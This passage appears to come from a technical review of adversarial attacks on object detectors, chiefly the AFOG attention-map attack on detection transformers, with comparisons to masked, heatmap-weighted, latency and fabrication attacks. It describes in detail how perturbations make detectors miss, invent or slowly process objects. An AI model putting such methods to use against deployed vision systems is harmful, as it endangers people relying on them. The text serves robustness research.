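In this example, two pixel values each have noise of 0.02 and a weight of 1. Increasing the first value further raises the error, so its noise has the same sign as the gradient. Decreasing the second value raises the error, so its noise has the opposite sign to the gradient. The noise step is 2/255, or 0.0078, the map step is 0.1 and the limit is 0.031. For illustration, the normalised map gradients are +1 for the first value and −1 for the second.

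At the agreeing pixel, the noise rises to 0.0278 and the weight to 1.1, so the image changes by 0.0306 instead of the 0.0278 it would change by without the map. At the opposing pixel, the noise falls to 0.0122 and the weight to 0.9, so the change is 0.0109 instead of 0.0122. Compared with a plain step, the agreeing pixel moves 36% further in the useful direction and the opposing pixel 16% further.

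If both slopes keep their direction, the attack continues as follows:

| Step | Agreeing, with map | Agreeing, no map | Opposing, with map | Opposing, no map | Weight of opposing pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.0306 | 0.0278 | 0.0109 | 0.0122 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.0310 | 0.0310 | 0.0035 | 0.0043 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.0310 | 0.0310 | −0.0025 | −0.0035 | 0.7 |
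| 4 | 0.0310 | 0.0310 | −0.0091 | −0.0114 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.0310 | 0.0310 | −0.0173 | −0.0192 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.0310 | 0.0310 | −0.0271 | −0.0271 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 0.0310 | 0.0310 | −0.0310 | −0.0310 | 1.1 |

The map helps the agreeing pixel for only one step. At the second step its product would be 0.0428 with the map and 0.0357 without it, and the projection clips both to 0.031. With the map, the opposing pixel starts faster but then falls behind where it would be without the map, because its weight has dropped to 0.7 by the time its noise changes sign. It catches up at the sixth step, and by the seventh both versions of the attack have produced the same change.

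Where slopes keep their direction, the map affects how quickly a pixel reaches the limit, but not where it ends up. The map doesn't make any new images available, because AFOG projects $A\odot P$ to within the same limit as PGD, and noise alone can produce any change that $A\odot P$ can. The map can only help by leading the search to a better image among these within ten steps.

The weights also don't reliably show how much each pixel changes. In the example, both slopes are equally strong and both pixels end at the limit. Yet if the weights keep updating after the projection starts to clip, they end at 2.0 and 1.4 after ten steps, and they differ only because of the random start. A bright point in an adversarial attention map therefore doesn't necessarily mark a larger change in the image.

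### Changing slopes and conflicting objects

The map can have a lasting effect where the gradient keeps changing sign. Suppose the error is highest when a pixel keeps its original value. PGD's steps are too large to settle there, so the noise may alternate between +0.0039 and −0.0039, with the gradient taking the opposite sign each time. With normalised gradients of −1, the weight would fall by 0.1 per step, halving the change after five steps and removing it after ten.

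In practice the weight would fall more slowly, because the map's gradient is proportional to the noise and this pixel's noise is only an eighth of the limit. The weight of a pixel with the same slope but with noise at the limit would change eight times as much. The map responds least when the noise is small, which is when this kind of damping has to work.

The update has no lasting damping effect on a pixel whose noise oscillates around a value other than zero. If the noise alternates between 0.016 and 0.024, for example, it stays positive while the gradient changes sign, so the pixel's weight alternately rises and falls. The update cannot directly detect overshooting because it compares the gradient with the noise, not with the previous gradient.

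The map also doesn't resolve the conflict in the earlier two-object example, where the summed slopes were $(1,-3,3,1)$. The first and last values both have a summed slope of 1, so with the same noise their weights get the same update, even though the two objects' slopes conflict strongly at the first value and agree at the last.

Suppose all four values have agreeing noise of 0.02 and we normalise by dividing by the largest map gradient. After one step, the middle weights are 1.1 and the outer weights are 1.03. The contested first value still moves to 0.0288, further than the 0.0278 it would reach with an unweighted step.

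### Noise outside the limit

As Jayasundara and colleagues write it, PGD clips the accumulated noise after every step. AFOG's pseudocode projects only the attacked image, so the accumulated noise $P$ can grow without bound. Over ten steps of 2/255, noise that starts at the permitted limit can reach 0.11, more than three times that limit.

This stored excess can delay a pixel's response when its gradient changes sign. For example, the gradient might push a pixel's noise up from 0.02 for six steps and then down for four. PGD clips the change at 0.031, then brings it back to almost zero. AFOG's noise rises to 0.067 and falls only to 0.036, so the change in the image stays at 0.031 throughout the last four steps, even with a constant weight of 1.

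That calculation passes the gradient straight through the projection. If the software differentiates the clipping instead, the gradient is zero beyond the limit, because a slightly larger product leaves the image unchanged. The pixel's noise and weight then stop updating, and the pixel stays at the limit until the attack ends. The two pixels in the worked example would end with weights of 1.2 and 1.1 instead of 2.0 and 1.4. The published equations and pseudocode don't specify which method AFOG uses.

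Yahn and colleagues switch the map off by setting its learning rate to zero, which keeps every weight at 1. Comparing AFOG with this version isolates the map's effect. According to the pseudocode, however, the version without the map is not standard PGD, because its unclipped noise can still accumulate outside the limit.

### Vanishing and fabrication

Yahn and colleagues also define two variants that aim for a specific kind of failure. Both use the same loop, map and noise as the standard attack, but replace the reference predictions with false ones and reverse the sign of the loss. This pulls the detector's output towards the reference instead of pushing it away.

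The vanishing variant, AFOG-V, uses an empty set as its reference. The training loss of a DETR-style detector pairs each reference object with one prediction and pushes the remaining predictions towards "no object". With an empty reference, there are no pairs for the box loss to compare, and the class loss pushes every prediction towards "no object".

The fabrication variant, AFOG-F, starts from the detector's clean output but removes the confidence threshold of 0.5, so the reference includes many weak predictions that the detector would normally discard. AFOG-F sets the confidence of each one to 1.0 and pulls the detector towards this enlarged set. Because the detector has already proposed the boxes, AFOG-F can create false detections by raising their confidence, without inventing new positions.

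TOG's fabrication attack is closer to the standard version of AFOG than to AFOG's own fabrication version, because TOG's attack and standard AFOG both increase the detector's error relative to its detections on the clean image. However, their effects differ. In examples from detection transformers, Yahn and colleagues saw standard AFOG cause missing objects and displaced boxes as well as false detections.

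The map's gradient comes from the attack's loss, so each attack variant learns its own map. For instance, a patch of empty sky could get high weights in a fabrication attack because a weak candidate box lies there, even if the patch has little influence on the detected objects.

### Inconsistencies in the published method

In Yahn and colleagues' paper, the equations add the gradient terms to $A$ and $P$, while the pseudocode subtracts them. For the same loss, one version would strengthen the attack and the other would undo it.

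The box and class losses have the same form, and the form of the box loss suggests how to reconcile the two:

$$L_{bbox}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x,o_i)-f(x_{adv},o_{adv,i})\big]$$

Here $o_i$ is a prediction on the clean image and $o_{adv,i}$ is its counterpart on the attacked image. The value for the clean image is constant, so only the attacked image contributes to the gradient. If $f$ is a confidence score, the loss grows as confidence in the original prediction falls, so the attack has to add the gradient. If $f$ is the detector's error, the loss falls as the error grows, so the attack has to subtract the gradient. This applies to the standard attack and both variants. The accompanying text doesn't settle which reading is intended, because it describes AFOG as maximising the loss and the two variants as minimising it. Since AFOG sharply lowers detectors' scores, the experiments presumably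 used the sign that matched their definition of $f$.

AFOG's projection step appears to keep each pixel value within $\epsilon$ of its value in the clean image. Yahn and colleagues describe the step as a projection onto a hypersphere of radius $\epsilon$ around the clean image, which suggests a Euclidean limit, but Chow and colleagues used nearly the same phrase for TOG and added that the radius is measured in a chosen norm. With the maximum-change norm, this "sphere" is a cube. AFOG's comparison with TOG lists 0.031 as the maximum change for both attacks.

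The perturbations are also too large for 0.031 to be a limit on Euclidean length. On a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels, such a limit would allow a root-mean-square change of 0.00003 per value, less than a hundredth of a brightness level. AFOG's average change is about 0.017, which on the same image would give a Euclidean length of at least 16.

The missing definition of the normalisation $\sigma$ has more practical consequences, because a map step of 0.1 could mean very different things:

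- Dividing by the largest gradient means that a pixel value with 1% of that gradient changes its weight by only 0.001 per step. A few extreme values could then leave most of the map close to 1.
- If $\sigma$ divides by the Euclidean length of the whole gradient, a typical weight on a 640 by 480 image changes by about 0.0001 per step. After ten steps the map would still be almost flat.
- Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives typical changes near 0.1, but a weight may then fall even where noise and gradient agree, if they agree less than average.
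- Rescaling all gradients to lie between 0 and 1 would, with the plus sign, let every weight grow and none shrink. The map would then work partly as a larger step size for the whole image.

The worked example applies only if the normalisation preserves signs and gives both pixels absolute values of 1. The choices in the AFOG code, which Yahn and colleagues have released, determine which of these attacks their experiments measured.

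### Does the map focus the perturbation?

Yahn and colleagues say the map focuses the perturbation on vulnerable regions, and Jayasundara and colleagues likewise describe it as concentrating the perturbation there. "Focus" suggests that AFOG leaves much of the image alone, but the distortion figures show that it changes nearly all of it. These are averages over 5,000 COCO images for four of the twelve detection transformers that Yahn and colleagues attacked:

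| Detector | Pixels changed | Average change | Structural similarity | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone | 97.1% | 0.0173 | 0.87 | 1.5 |
| DINO with a Swin-L backbone | 97.2% | 0.0175 | 0.87 | 7.1 |
| EVA, with over a billion parameters | 96.7% | 0.0172 | 0.82 | 54.3 |
| DETA | 96.6% | 0.0170 | 0.81 | 13.2 |

An average change of 0.0173 is about 4.4 of the 255 brightness steps. Structural similarity compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 if they are identical. The differences in time mostly reflect how long each detector takes to run, since the map adds very little computation.

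The attack changes between 96.5% and 97.2% of pixels across all twelve detectors and both variants. If the maps were switching off large regions, this share would probably vary more with the detector and the goal of the attack. The remaining 3% or so may have little to do with the map, because the perturbation cannot darken a black pixel or brighten a white one.

Even with these figures, the map could concentrate the perturbation quite strongly while altering almost every pixel. The count treats a change of 0.0001 the same as a change of 0.031. With an average change of 0.0173, as much as 55% of the image could be at the limit while the rest barely changed.

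The reported Euclidean distance doesn't help either. For DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone, it is 0.0322, which is far too small to be the ordinary Euclidean length of such a perturbation. It also can't be the root-mean-square change per pixel value, because that could not exceed the limit of 0.0314. Yahn and colleagues must have scaled the distance in some other way, but they give no formula.

AFOG's random starting noise has an average size of about 0.0157, and the final perturbation is only a tenth larger. If every slope kept its direction, ten steps of 2/255 would bring every pixel to the limit, and the average change would be close to 0.031. Many pixels must therefore have stopped short of the limit. This could be because slopes changed sign during the attack, the noise step was smaller than 2/255, or the map's weights were low. The distortion figures cover AFOG and its two variants but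 not the attack without a map, so they cannot be used to tell these explanations apart.

AFOG's updates include no mechanism for reducing distortion in unimportant regions. Yahn and colleagues formally define the problem as finding an adversarial image as close as possible to the clean one, but their loss does not penalise the size of the change. A pixel's weight falls only if its noise currently works against the attack, so being unimportant does not lower it. Where the slope of the loss is close to zero, the map's gradient is also close to zero. If the normalisation leaves zero at zero, the weight then stays near 1 and the noise keeps changing by full signed steps.

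A better test of focus would compare the average change inside and outside the objects for the same images, with the map on and off. The map concentrates the perturbation if turning it on raises the share of the total change that falls on high-weight regions. To test separately whether such concentration makes the attack stronger, an experimenter can confine the noise to regions chosen in advance, without a learned map.

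## Experiments with regions chosen by a fixed rule

Before AFOG, attacks that favoured some parts of an image chose them by a fixed rule, such as targeting the detected objects, the empty regions, or whatever the detector responds to most strongly. Experimenters can remove the rule and keep the rest of the attack to test fairly directly whether the placement of a perturbation matters. Most of these tests date from 2019 to 2023 and involve convolutional detectors.

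A fixed map can weight either the pixels or the terms of the loss. Pixel weights multiply each PGD step, so they set how far each pixel moves, and a pixel with weight zero does not change. Loss weights $w_j$ multiply the separate terms in $L=\sum_j w_jL_j$, where each term belongs to one output or one internal feature of the detector. They can change the direction in which each pixel moves, but not the size of the signed step. The linear argument against maps under a per-pixel limit applies only to pixel weights. Loss weights change the attack's objective, so they may help even where pixel weights cannot.

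### Squares around the detected objects

Liao and colleagues designed Fast Local Attack on the premise that most of a whole-image perturbation is useless. Their target, CenterNet, outputs a grid of class scores in which each detected object appears as a high-scoring point at its centre. The attack draws a square of side $R^*$ around every point it targets, sets a mask to 1 inside the squares and 0 elsewhere, and multiplies each signed step by the mask. After each step it drops the points it has successfully attacked and redraws the mask, so the area it perturbs shrinks as detections fail.

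On COCO, the attack cut CenterNet's mAP from 29 to 0.6 with one backbone and from 38 to 0.8 with another, while changing 36% to 38% of the pixels. On VOC, its root-mean-square change was about 0.006, twice that of DAG, even though DAG changed over 99% of the pixels. The DAG figures are for attacks on a different detector, Faster R-CNN.

Liao and colleagues also varied the size of the squares. The attack grew stronger up to a side of 16 pixels and then levelled off or weakened slightly. By then it had removed nearly all of the mAP, so there was little left to gain. The time per image kept falling until the squares reached 48 pixels, so the extra pixels probably still helped the attack finish in fewer steps.

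Xie, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Important Pixels for Anchor-free Detectors*, made a cleaner comparison. They ran one attack on CenterNet with three choices of region: the whole image, squares of side 60 around the target points, and what they call the semantic region. To find the semantic region, they take the gradient of the target points' class scores with respect to the features in each of four network layers. They rescale each gradient map to run from 0 to 1, enlarge it to the size of the image, and keep the pixels where all four maps $\hat G_i$ exceed 0.5:

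$$M=\prod_{i=1}^{4}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat G_i>0.5\big]$$

The attack took at most 30 steps, under a limit of 5% of the brightness range, or about 13 of 255 levels. The table gives the mAP that remained:

| Backbone and dataset | Clean | Whole image | Squares | Semantic region | Pixels changed (squares / semantic) | Seconds (whole / squares / semantic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, VOC | 71 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 32% / 26% | 0.7 / 1.6 / 2.2 |
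| DLA-34, VOC | 79 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 32% / 28% | 1.2 / 3.1 / 4.0 |
| ResNet-18, COCO | 28 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 38% / 30% | 2.4 / 3.4 / 4.7 |
| DLA-34, COCO | 37 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 39% / 31% | 4.9 / 6.3 / 8.5 |

The whole-image attack was the fastest, and it was at least as strong as the other two in every row. Restricting the region made the perturbation less visible but the attack slightly weaker. The loss of strength might be larger under a tighter limit, because here all three versions left the detector almost useless.

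The masks did not redirect the perturbation towards the objects either. On COCO with the ResNet-18 backbone, the squares cut the changed area from 99% to 38% of the image, and the Euclidean size of the perturbation fell from 5.8 to 3.2 units. If the remaining pixels had changed as much as before, it would have fallen to about 3.6. The remaining pixels therefore did not change more than before, as expected under a per-pixel limit.

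In crowded scenes, the squares cover much of the image because every target point gets its own, and each takes up 1.4% of a 512 by 512 input. A fixed side length also suits some objects better than others. In one example, squares with 50-pixel sides missed the faces of a person and a dog, while squares with 120-pixel sides included needless background. The semantic region follows the objects' outlines more closely, but the responses are rescaled across all objects together, so a small object with a weak response could fall below the threshold when a large one dominates.

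Small objects nevertheless proved easier to attack than large ones. Xie, Hu and colleagues suggest this is because a large object covers more points on CenterNet's score grid, all of which the attack has to defeat. If a later step aimed at one object restores the detection of a close neighbour, the attack does not respond, because a point that has left the target set cannot re-enter it.

A sparse version of the attack chooses individual pixels instead of regions. It approximates the detector's decision boundary by a plane and tries to reach that plane by changing few pixels. Changing 0.4% of the pixels cut mAP from 28 to 2.7 with the ResNet-18 backbone on COCO. The search took 50 seconds per image, compared with 2.4 seconds for the whole-image attack.

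### Lighter penalties near the objects

Li and colleagues use a softer rule, which permits changes anywhere but penalises them less on the objects. Their attack minimises a loss that hides the objects plus a penalty on distortion, and an object-wise heatmap weights the penalty at each pixel. Apart from a constant factor, the weights are

$$H(x,y)=\begin{cases}\sqrt{\dfrac{(x-x_c)^2+(y-y_c)^2}{w^2+h^2}} & \text{inside an enlarged object box}\\[2mm] 1 & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

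where $(x_c,y_c)$ is the centre of the box and $w$ and $h$ are its original width and height. The enlarged box is 1.5 times as wide and as high. The weight is zero at the object's centre, 0.5 at the corners of the original box and 1 in the background. In the adaptive version, objects that the attack has defeated lose their reduced weights, so their pixels return to the full penalty.

The ablation compares a uniform penalty with the heatmap, first without and then with this adaptive step. Scores are mAP at an IoU of 0.5, and distortion is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the attacked images resemble the originals more closely:

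| Penalty | Faster R-CNN on COCO: mAP | Distortion | Oriented R-CNN on aerial images: mAP | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.8 | 1.12 | 11.5 | 0.177 |
| Heatmap | 1.8 | 1.57 | 5.7 | 0.195 |
| Adaptive heatmap | 1.5 | 1.96 | 4.0 | 0.268 |

The heatmap strengthens the attack on both detectors, but it also lets the perturbation grow, because its weights never exceed those of the uniform penalty. On COCO, distortion rose by 40% with the plain heatmap, which could account for much of the gain. A fair control would lower the uniform penalty until the distortion matched. The aerial result is more persuasive because mAP halved while distortion rose by only 10%. Those images contain many small, crowded objects, and the heatmap adapts to their size, unlike Liao's fixed squares. The formula doesn't specify which weight applies where enlarged boxes overlap, although such overlaps must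 be common in dense scenes.

Another result suggests that the heatmap does not make the attack stronger. When Li and colleagues replaced it with ordinary clipping over the whole image, mAP fell further, to 1.1, apparently with Faster R-CNN. The image quality score PSNR-B, for which higher is better, rose from 40.7 to 42.3. Li and colleagues acknowledge that perturbing a larger area strengthens the attack, and they present the heatmap mainly as a way to control where the perturbation goes.

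They also compared the full attack with PGD at similar image quality. On Faster R-CNN, PGD with a limit of 3 brightness levels reduced the mAP to 8.0 at a PSNR-B of 39.4, while their attack reduced it to 1.5 at 40.7. The heatmap is only one source of this gap, because their attack also uses three losses, chooses target boxes differently and runs 50 steps of an adaptive optimiser. After ten steps, their attack reduced the mAP to 2.3 at a PSNR-B of 36.5. PGD with a limit of 8 levels reached a similar mAP of 2.4, but at a lower PSNR-B of 34.4.

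The tests included two detection transformers, with the same settings as for the convolutional detectors. Deformable DETR's accuracy fell from 60.7 to 12.3 on COCO, and AO2-DETR's fell from 85.0 to 8.6 on aerial images. In the COCO tests, only Sparse R-CNN and VFNet kept a larger share of their accuracy than Deformable DETR, and the differences were small.

### The background

Li's own attack also relies on the background, though less than PGD does. Confining it to the objects raised Oriented R-CNN's mAP from 4.0 to 19.0. With the soft heatmap, the same detector's mAP was 4.0, so an attack can treat the objects differently and still perturb the background.

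Masking weakened the attack much more here than on CenterNet, partly because the masks were smaller. The squares used on CenterNet covered over 30% of the image, far more than the boxes around tiny objects in aerial images, and included a margin around most objects. Perturbing that margin alone may give much of the benefit of perturbing the background. The CenterNet attack could also change pixels by up to 13 brightness levels, compared with 8 for PGD.

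Such tests exclude the background from the attack. A full comparison also needs the opposite test, which perturbs only the background and leaves every object untouched. A background attack has to work through context, such as the road around a car or the table under a cup. Large objects should be the hardest to attack this way, because their own pixels supply most of the evidence. Small objects in crowded scenes should be easier, unless the objects leave too little background to perturb.

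Attacks can also use the background to create false objects. Most convolutional detectors finish with non-maximum suppression, which compares candidate boxes in pairs, so its running time grows roughly with the square of the number of boxes. In *Overload*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) exploit this in a latency attack, which aims to slow the detector down. Their loss rewards high confidence in every candidate box, and a map they call spatial attention directs the perturbation towards areas with few boxes.

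The map does act on pixels. The attack divides the image into a grid of $m\times m$ cells and counts the predicted boxes in each. It lowers a cell's weight $W_{i,j}$ if the cell is already dense or if the attack cannot produce more boxes there, and then updates the image with

$$x^{adv}_{i,j}=x_{i,j}+\eta\,W_{i,j}\,\nabla_{x_{i,j}}L$$

A counting rule, not a gradient, updates the weights during the attack. The image update uses the raw gradient instead of its sign, so it already changes sensitive pixels more without the map.

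Chen, Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 COCO images, with the detector YOLOv5s running on a Jetson NX, a small computer for embedded systems. The attack raised the median processing time from 16.4 to 217.8 milliseconds. YOLOv5s can output at most 25,200 candidates, and the attack produced more than 20,000 on over 90% of the images. In a simulated video pipeline, the frame rate dropped from 43.5 to 4.3 frames per second. The A100, a fast data-centre processor, slowed down less, from 16 to 54 milliseconds per image. These figures show the combined effect of the loss and the map.

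The number of real objects in the scene makes little difference to this attack. The clean images for which Chen, Chen and colleagues list counts produced between 0 and 234 candidates, a tiny share of the total after the attack. Running time depended far more on how many boxes entered non-maximum suppression than on how many survived it. Spreading out the false boxes therefore helps mainly by finding places where the attack can still create more of them, and less by protecting them from suppression.

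*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes a related attack, RPB, whose masks use the distribution of objects to place false boxes where they interfere least with one another. RPB raised the number of candidates on YOLOv5s from 101 to about 19,000. Neither result carries over directly to DETR-style detectors, which lack this final step.

### Attacking only the strongest outputs

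A detector has far more outputs than there are objects in an image. For one COCO image, Cilloni, Walter and Fleming (2022), in *Focused Adversarial Attacks*, counted about 8 million class scores from the detector RetinaNet and found 99.98% of them at or below 0.05. They reasoned that an attack on the whole output wastes effort on noise, and proposed a loss that includes only scores above a threshold $t$:

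$$FA(\hat y,t)=\sum_i\sum_j\max(0,\hat y_{ij}-t)$$

Here $\hat y_{ij}$ is the score for class $j$ at candidate location $i$. The attack lowers this sum in signed steps, and the rule selects outputs rather than pixels.

Even so, the attacked images are perturbed less away from the objects. On average, they changed about 10% less than with PGD under the same settings. Cilloni and colleagues attribute this to steps outside the sensitive regions, which go in random directions and partly cancel out. The perturbation thus concentrates on the objects as a by-product of the loss, without a mask.

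With five steps on VOC, Cilloni and colleagues' focused attack cut SSD300's mAP from 68.6 to 4.8 and Faster R-CNN's from 77.8 to 5.6, while their PGD baseline cut them only to 53.1 and 38.8. This baseline is unusually weak. In Li's tests on COCO, PGD cut Faster R-CNN's mAP at an IoU of 0.5 from 51.0 to as little as 2.4. Cilloni and colleagues set the step size to the perturbation limit divided by the number of steps, so a pixel reaches the limit only if every step goes in the same direction, and later steps cannot make up for a wrong one. The focused attack also replaces the baseline's whole loss, not just the rule for selecting outputs.

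On 500 COCO images with Faster R-CNN, the five-step attack worked best with a threshold near 0.5 and became weaker at higher or lower thresholds. A one-step version worked best at 0.8 to 0.9. Selecting outputs therefore affects the attack's strength, but the best selection depends on the attack and the detector. On SSD300, a threshold of 0.5 often excluded every score and left no gradient, so Cilloni and colleagues used 0.1. The rule saved little time, with five steps taking 677 milliseconds compared with 705 for PGD.

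Such a rule could help in scenes with many objects, because an object drops out of the sum once its scores fall below the threshold, and the attack can then focus on the others. However, an object whose scores start below the threshold is left out unless its scores rise. Small or partly hidden objects often have low scores, but detecting them can still raise mAP. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing a fixed number of candidates per object. For one aerial detector, RoI Transformer, increasing the number of candidates chosen by overlap from 5 to 50 lowered the mAP after the attack from 20.8 to 9.0.

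### Weights on features and relevance

An attack can also apply weights to the features inside a detector. Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA), which Wei and colleagues presented in 2019, trains a generator network to produce perturbations. Its loss combines a class term with a multi-scale attention feature loss on those features. Cilloni and colleagues report that UEA cut Faster R-CNN's mAP on VOC from 70 to 5 and SSD300's from 68 to 20. These scores reflect the whole attack, so they do not isolate the effect of the attention weights. The generator takes several days to train.

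*Relevance Attack on Detectors* (2020) changes an image to suppress the relevance shown in a heatmap. The heatmap comes from relevance propagation, which traces an output score back through the network and gives each part of the image a share according to its contribution. Earlier versions traced a single output, which suits a classifier. A detector's result depends on many outputs, so the attack uses a multi-node version that combines several of them in one heatmap.

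*Semantic-Based Adversarial Attack and Its Transferability*, Chen's bachelor's thesis, describes the same kind of heatmap and gives a rationale for attacking it. Different detectors produce similar heatmaps for the same image, so a perturbation that disrupts one detector's heatmap may also disrupt those of others. In Chen's tests, the attack nearly halved the mAP of seven detectors whose gradients it had not used. Chen calls the heatmap "attention", but it is neither self-attention nor a set of weights on the perturbation. The attack combines many outputs, so it can cover a whole scene at once. Combining them may also hide failures, because the total relevance can fall a long way while one small object keeps enough relevance to remain detected.

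The most informative ablation of weights inside a loss comes from an attack that fabricates objects. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection*, present TFA (targeted feature space attack), which makes a detector report, for example, a cat in an image without one. The attack takes a guide image that does contain a cat and pushes the victim image's internal features towards those of the guide:

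$$L=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\big|\,w^c_i\,w^s_i\odot(v^{adv}_i-v^g_i)\big|^2$$

Here $v^{adv}_i$ and $v^g_i$ are channel $i$ of the features for the victim and the guide. Each of the $F$ channels is a grid of values, with height $H$ and width $W$, that tends to respond to one kind of pattern. The class weight $w^c_i$ is the average gradient of the cat score with respect to the channel, with negative values set to zero, so it selects channels that count as evidence for a cat. The spatial weight $w^s_i$ is the guide's feature value at each position, with negative values set to zero, so it selects places where the channel responds strongly, which usually contain an object.

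Zhang and colleagues attacked 1,000 COCO images with eight target classes each, using 80 steps. They counted an attack as successful if the detector reported the target object. The limit was 16 brightness levels for Faster R-CNN and 8 for YOLOv5:

| Weights in the loss | Success on Faster R-CNN | Success on YOLOv5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.3% | 90.9% |
| Class only | 32.0% | 94.8% |
| Spatial only | 29.0% | 94.0% |
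| Both | 42.1% | 96.1% |

On Faster R-CNN, the two weights together added almost 16 points, nearly twice the sum of their separate gains. Larger steps cannot explain the improvement, because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so multiplying all the weights by the same number would change nothing. Selecting features therefore helped under a strict per-pixel limit, whereas selecting pixels under such a limit had not helped on CenterNet. On YOLOv5, the unweighted attack already succeeded so often that the weights could add little.

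Even without weights, the feature loss did better on Faster R-CNN than two attacks on the final output, which succeeded in 17.2% and 21.6% of cases. Zhang and colleagues had adapted both attacks, one of them TOG, to fabricate objects. TFA's success on Faster R-CNN fell to 8.0% when the limit was lowered from 16 brightness levels to 8.

The weights depend only on the guide image, not on how many objects the victim image contains. If real objects occupy the area where the cat appears in the guide, the attack has to overwrite their features, but the loss does not measure whether the detector still finds them. TFA still succeeded in 90.5% of attacks on Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, a dataset of driving scenes that often show many vehicles at once.

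A very small object in the guide image is more likely to cause problems because it occupies only a few feature positions. Zhang and colleagues found that guides with a complete, clearly visible object worked best. For dogs, success on Faster R-CNN ranged from 50.4% to 58.7% depending on the guide. That spread of about 8 points is close to the 9 points that the two weights added for dogs in the ablation, which used one guide image per class.

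## How much the learned map adds over attacks without attention

Yahn and colleagues measured what the learned map contributes to AFOG by comparing the full attack with a version that keeps every weight at 1. They used adversarial mAP, the detector's mAP on attacked images, which is lower when the attack is stronger. The map improved the attack by 15.1% on average on this measure, and by 30.6% in the best case, against the InternImage detector. Their abstract describes the result as a gain over "non-attention baselines", but the only baseline in this test is AFOG without its map.

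### What the percentages mean in points

Percentage differences can look large when the scores are close to zero. InternImage scored 56.9 on clean images and 7.3 under AFOG with the map. Yahn and colleagues don't give its score without the map, and they don't specify which score the 30.6% is a share of. If $m$ is the missing score, the two natural readings are

$$\frac{m-7.3}{m}=0.306\;\Rightarrow\;m\approx 10.5,\qquad \frac{m-7.3}{7.3}=0.306\;\Rightarrow\;m\approx 9.5$$

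The attack without the learned map took 46 or 47 points off InternImage's mAP, about 95% of the total drop, and adding the map took off another 2 or 3. The gain in points was probably smaller on most of the other detectors. For example, DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone scored 4.1 with the map, so an average gain of 15.1% would put its score without the map at 4.7 or 4.8.

The gain is probably real, even though Yahn and colleagues report no repeated runs or error margins. AFOG draws new starting noise for every image, so lucky and unlucky starts should largely cancel out over 5,000 images. The average also covers many detectors, although seven of the twelve detection transformers in the study are the same detector, DINO, with different backbones.

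The test may still slightly favour the map. Yahn and colleagues tuned the map step on three detectors but describe no similar search for the noise step, which is the setting most likely to strengthen the version without a map. The map can lengthen AFOG's early steps by about a fifth, so a longer noise step might help the version without a map recover part of the 15.1%.

All of these scores are also close to zero. If an attack leaves a detector with 4 points of mAP, a better attack can remove at most 4 more. A smaller perturbation limit, with the step size reduced in proportion, would leave more mAP and make any benefit from the learned map easier to detect.

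### Changing the objective instead

AFOG's vanishing and fabrication variants help to put the map's effect in proportion, because they keep the learned map and change only the objective. The table gives the mAP that Yahn and colleagues measured for each, with the means added:

| Detector | Parameters (millions) | Clean | Standard | Vanishing | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 40 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
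| DETR, ResNet-101 | 76 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| Deformable DETR | 40 | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 48 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| AlignDETR | 48 | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| DINO, ViTDet | 108 | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 219 | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 217 | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| DINO, InternImage | 241 | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 229 | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
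| DINO, EVA | 1,037 | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| DETA | 219 | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Mean | | 53.2 | 8.7 | 2.7 | 6.1 |

Switching from the standard objective to the vanishing objective cut adversarial mAP by about half or more on ten of the twelve detectors. It made almost no difference on the other two, the original DETR models. On InternImage, where the learned map helped most, the map lowered mAP by 2 or 3 points and the vanishing objective lowered it by another 4.5. The vanishing objective lowered mAP by 16.5 points on AlignDETR and 21.9 on DETA.

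AlignDETR and DETA resisted the standard attack far better than the other detectors, and their backbones don't explain the difference. AlignDETR and the smallest DINO model both use a ResNet-50, but AlignDETR kept 18.1 points and the DINO model kept 5.3. DETA, which has a Swin-L backbone, kept 25.6 points, while DINO with the same type of backbone kept 7.3. These gaps nearly disappear under the vanishing attack, where AlignDETR kept 1.6 points and the smallest DINO model 1.5, while DETA kept 3.7 and the Swin-L DINO 2.4.

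The difference may lie in how the detectors relate predictions to objects. AlignDETR's training loss accounts for the overlap between boxes, and DETA assigns predictions to objects by overlap and then applies non-maximum suppression. The standard attack raises the detector's error on a list of reference objects, so its loss may guide the attack poorly when the detector uses a different matching rule. The vanishing attack uses an empty list, so it has nothing to match. Yahn and colleagues did not test this explanation, but the scores show that the learned map could not make up for an unsuitable objective.

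Their best-known figure is also due more to the objective than to the map. They report that AFOG reduces mAP by a factor of up to 37.8. The fabrication variant produced that result on AlignDETR, lowering mAP from 51.4 to 1.36. The standard attack reduced the same detector's score by a factor of only 2.8, and its best results were factors of about 14, on ViTDet and ConvNeXt. The vanishing variant produced a larger reduction than 37.8, taking ViTDet from 54.9 to 0.9, a factor of about 60. Such ratios depend heavily on rounding, since the factor would be 65 if the unrounded score was 0.85 and 58 if it was 0.95.

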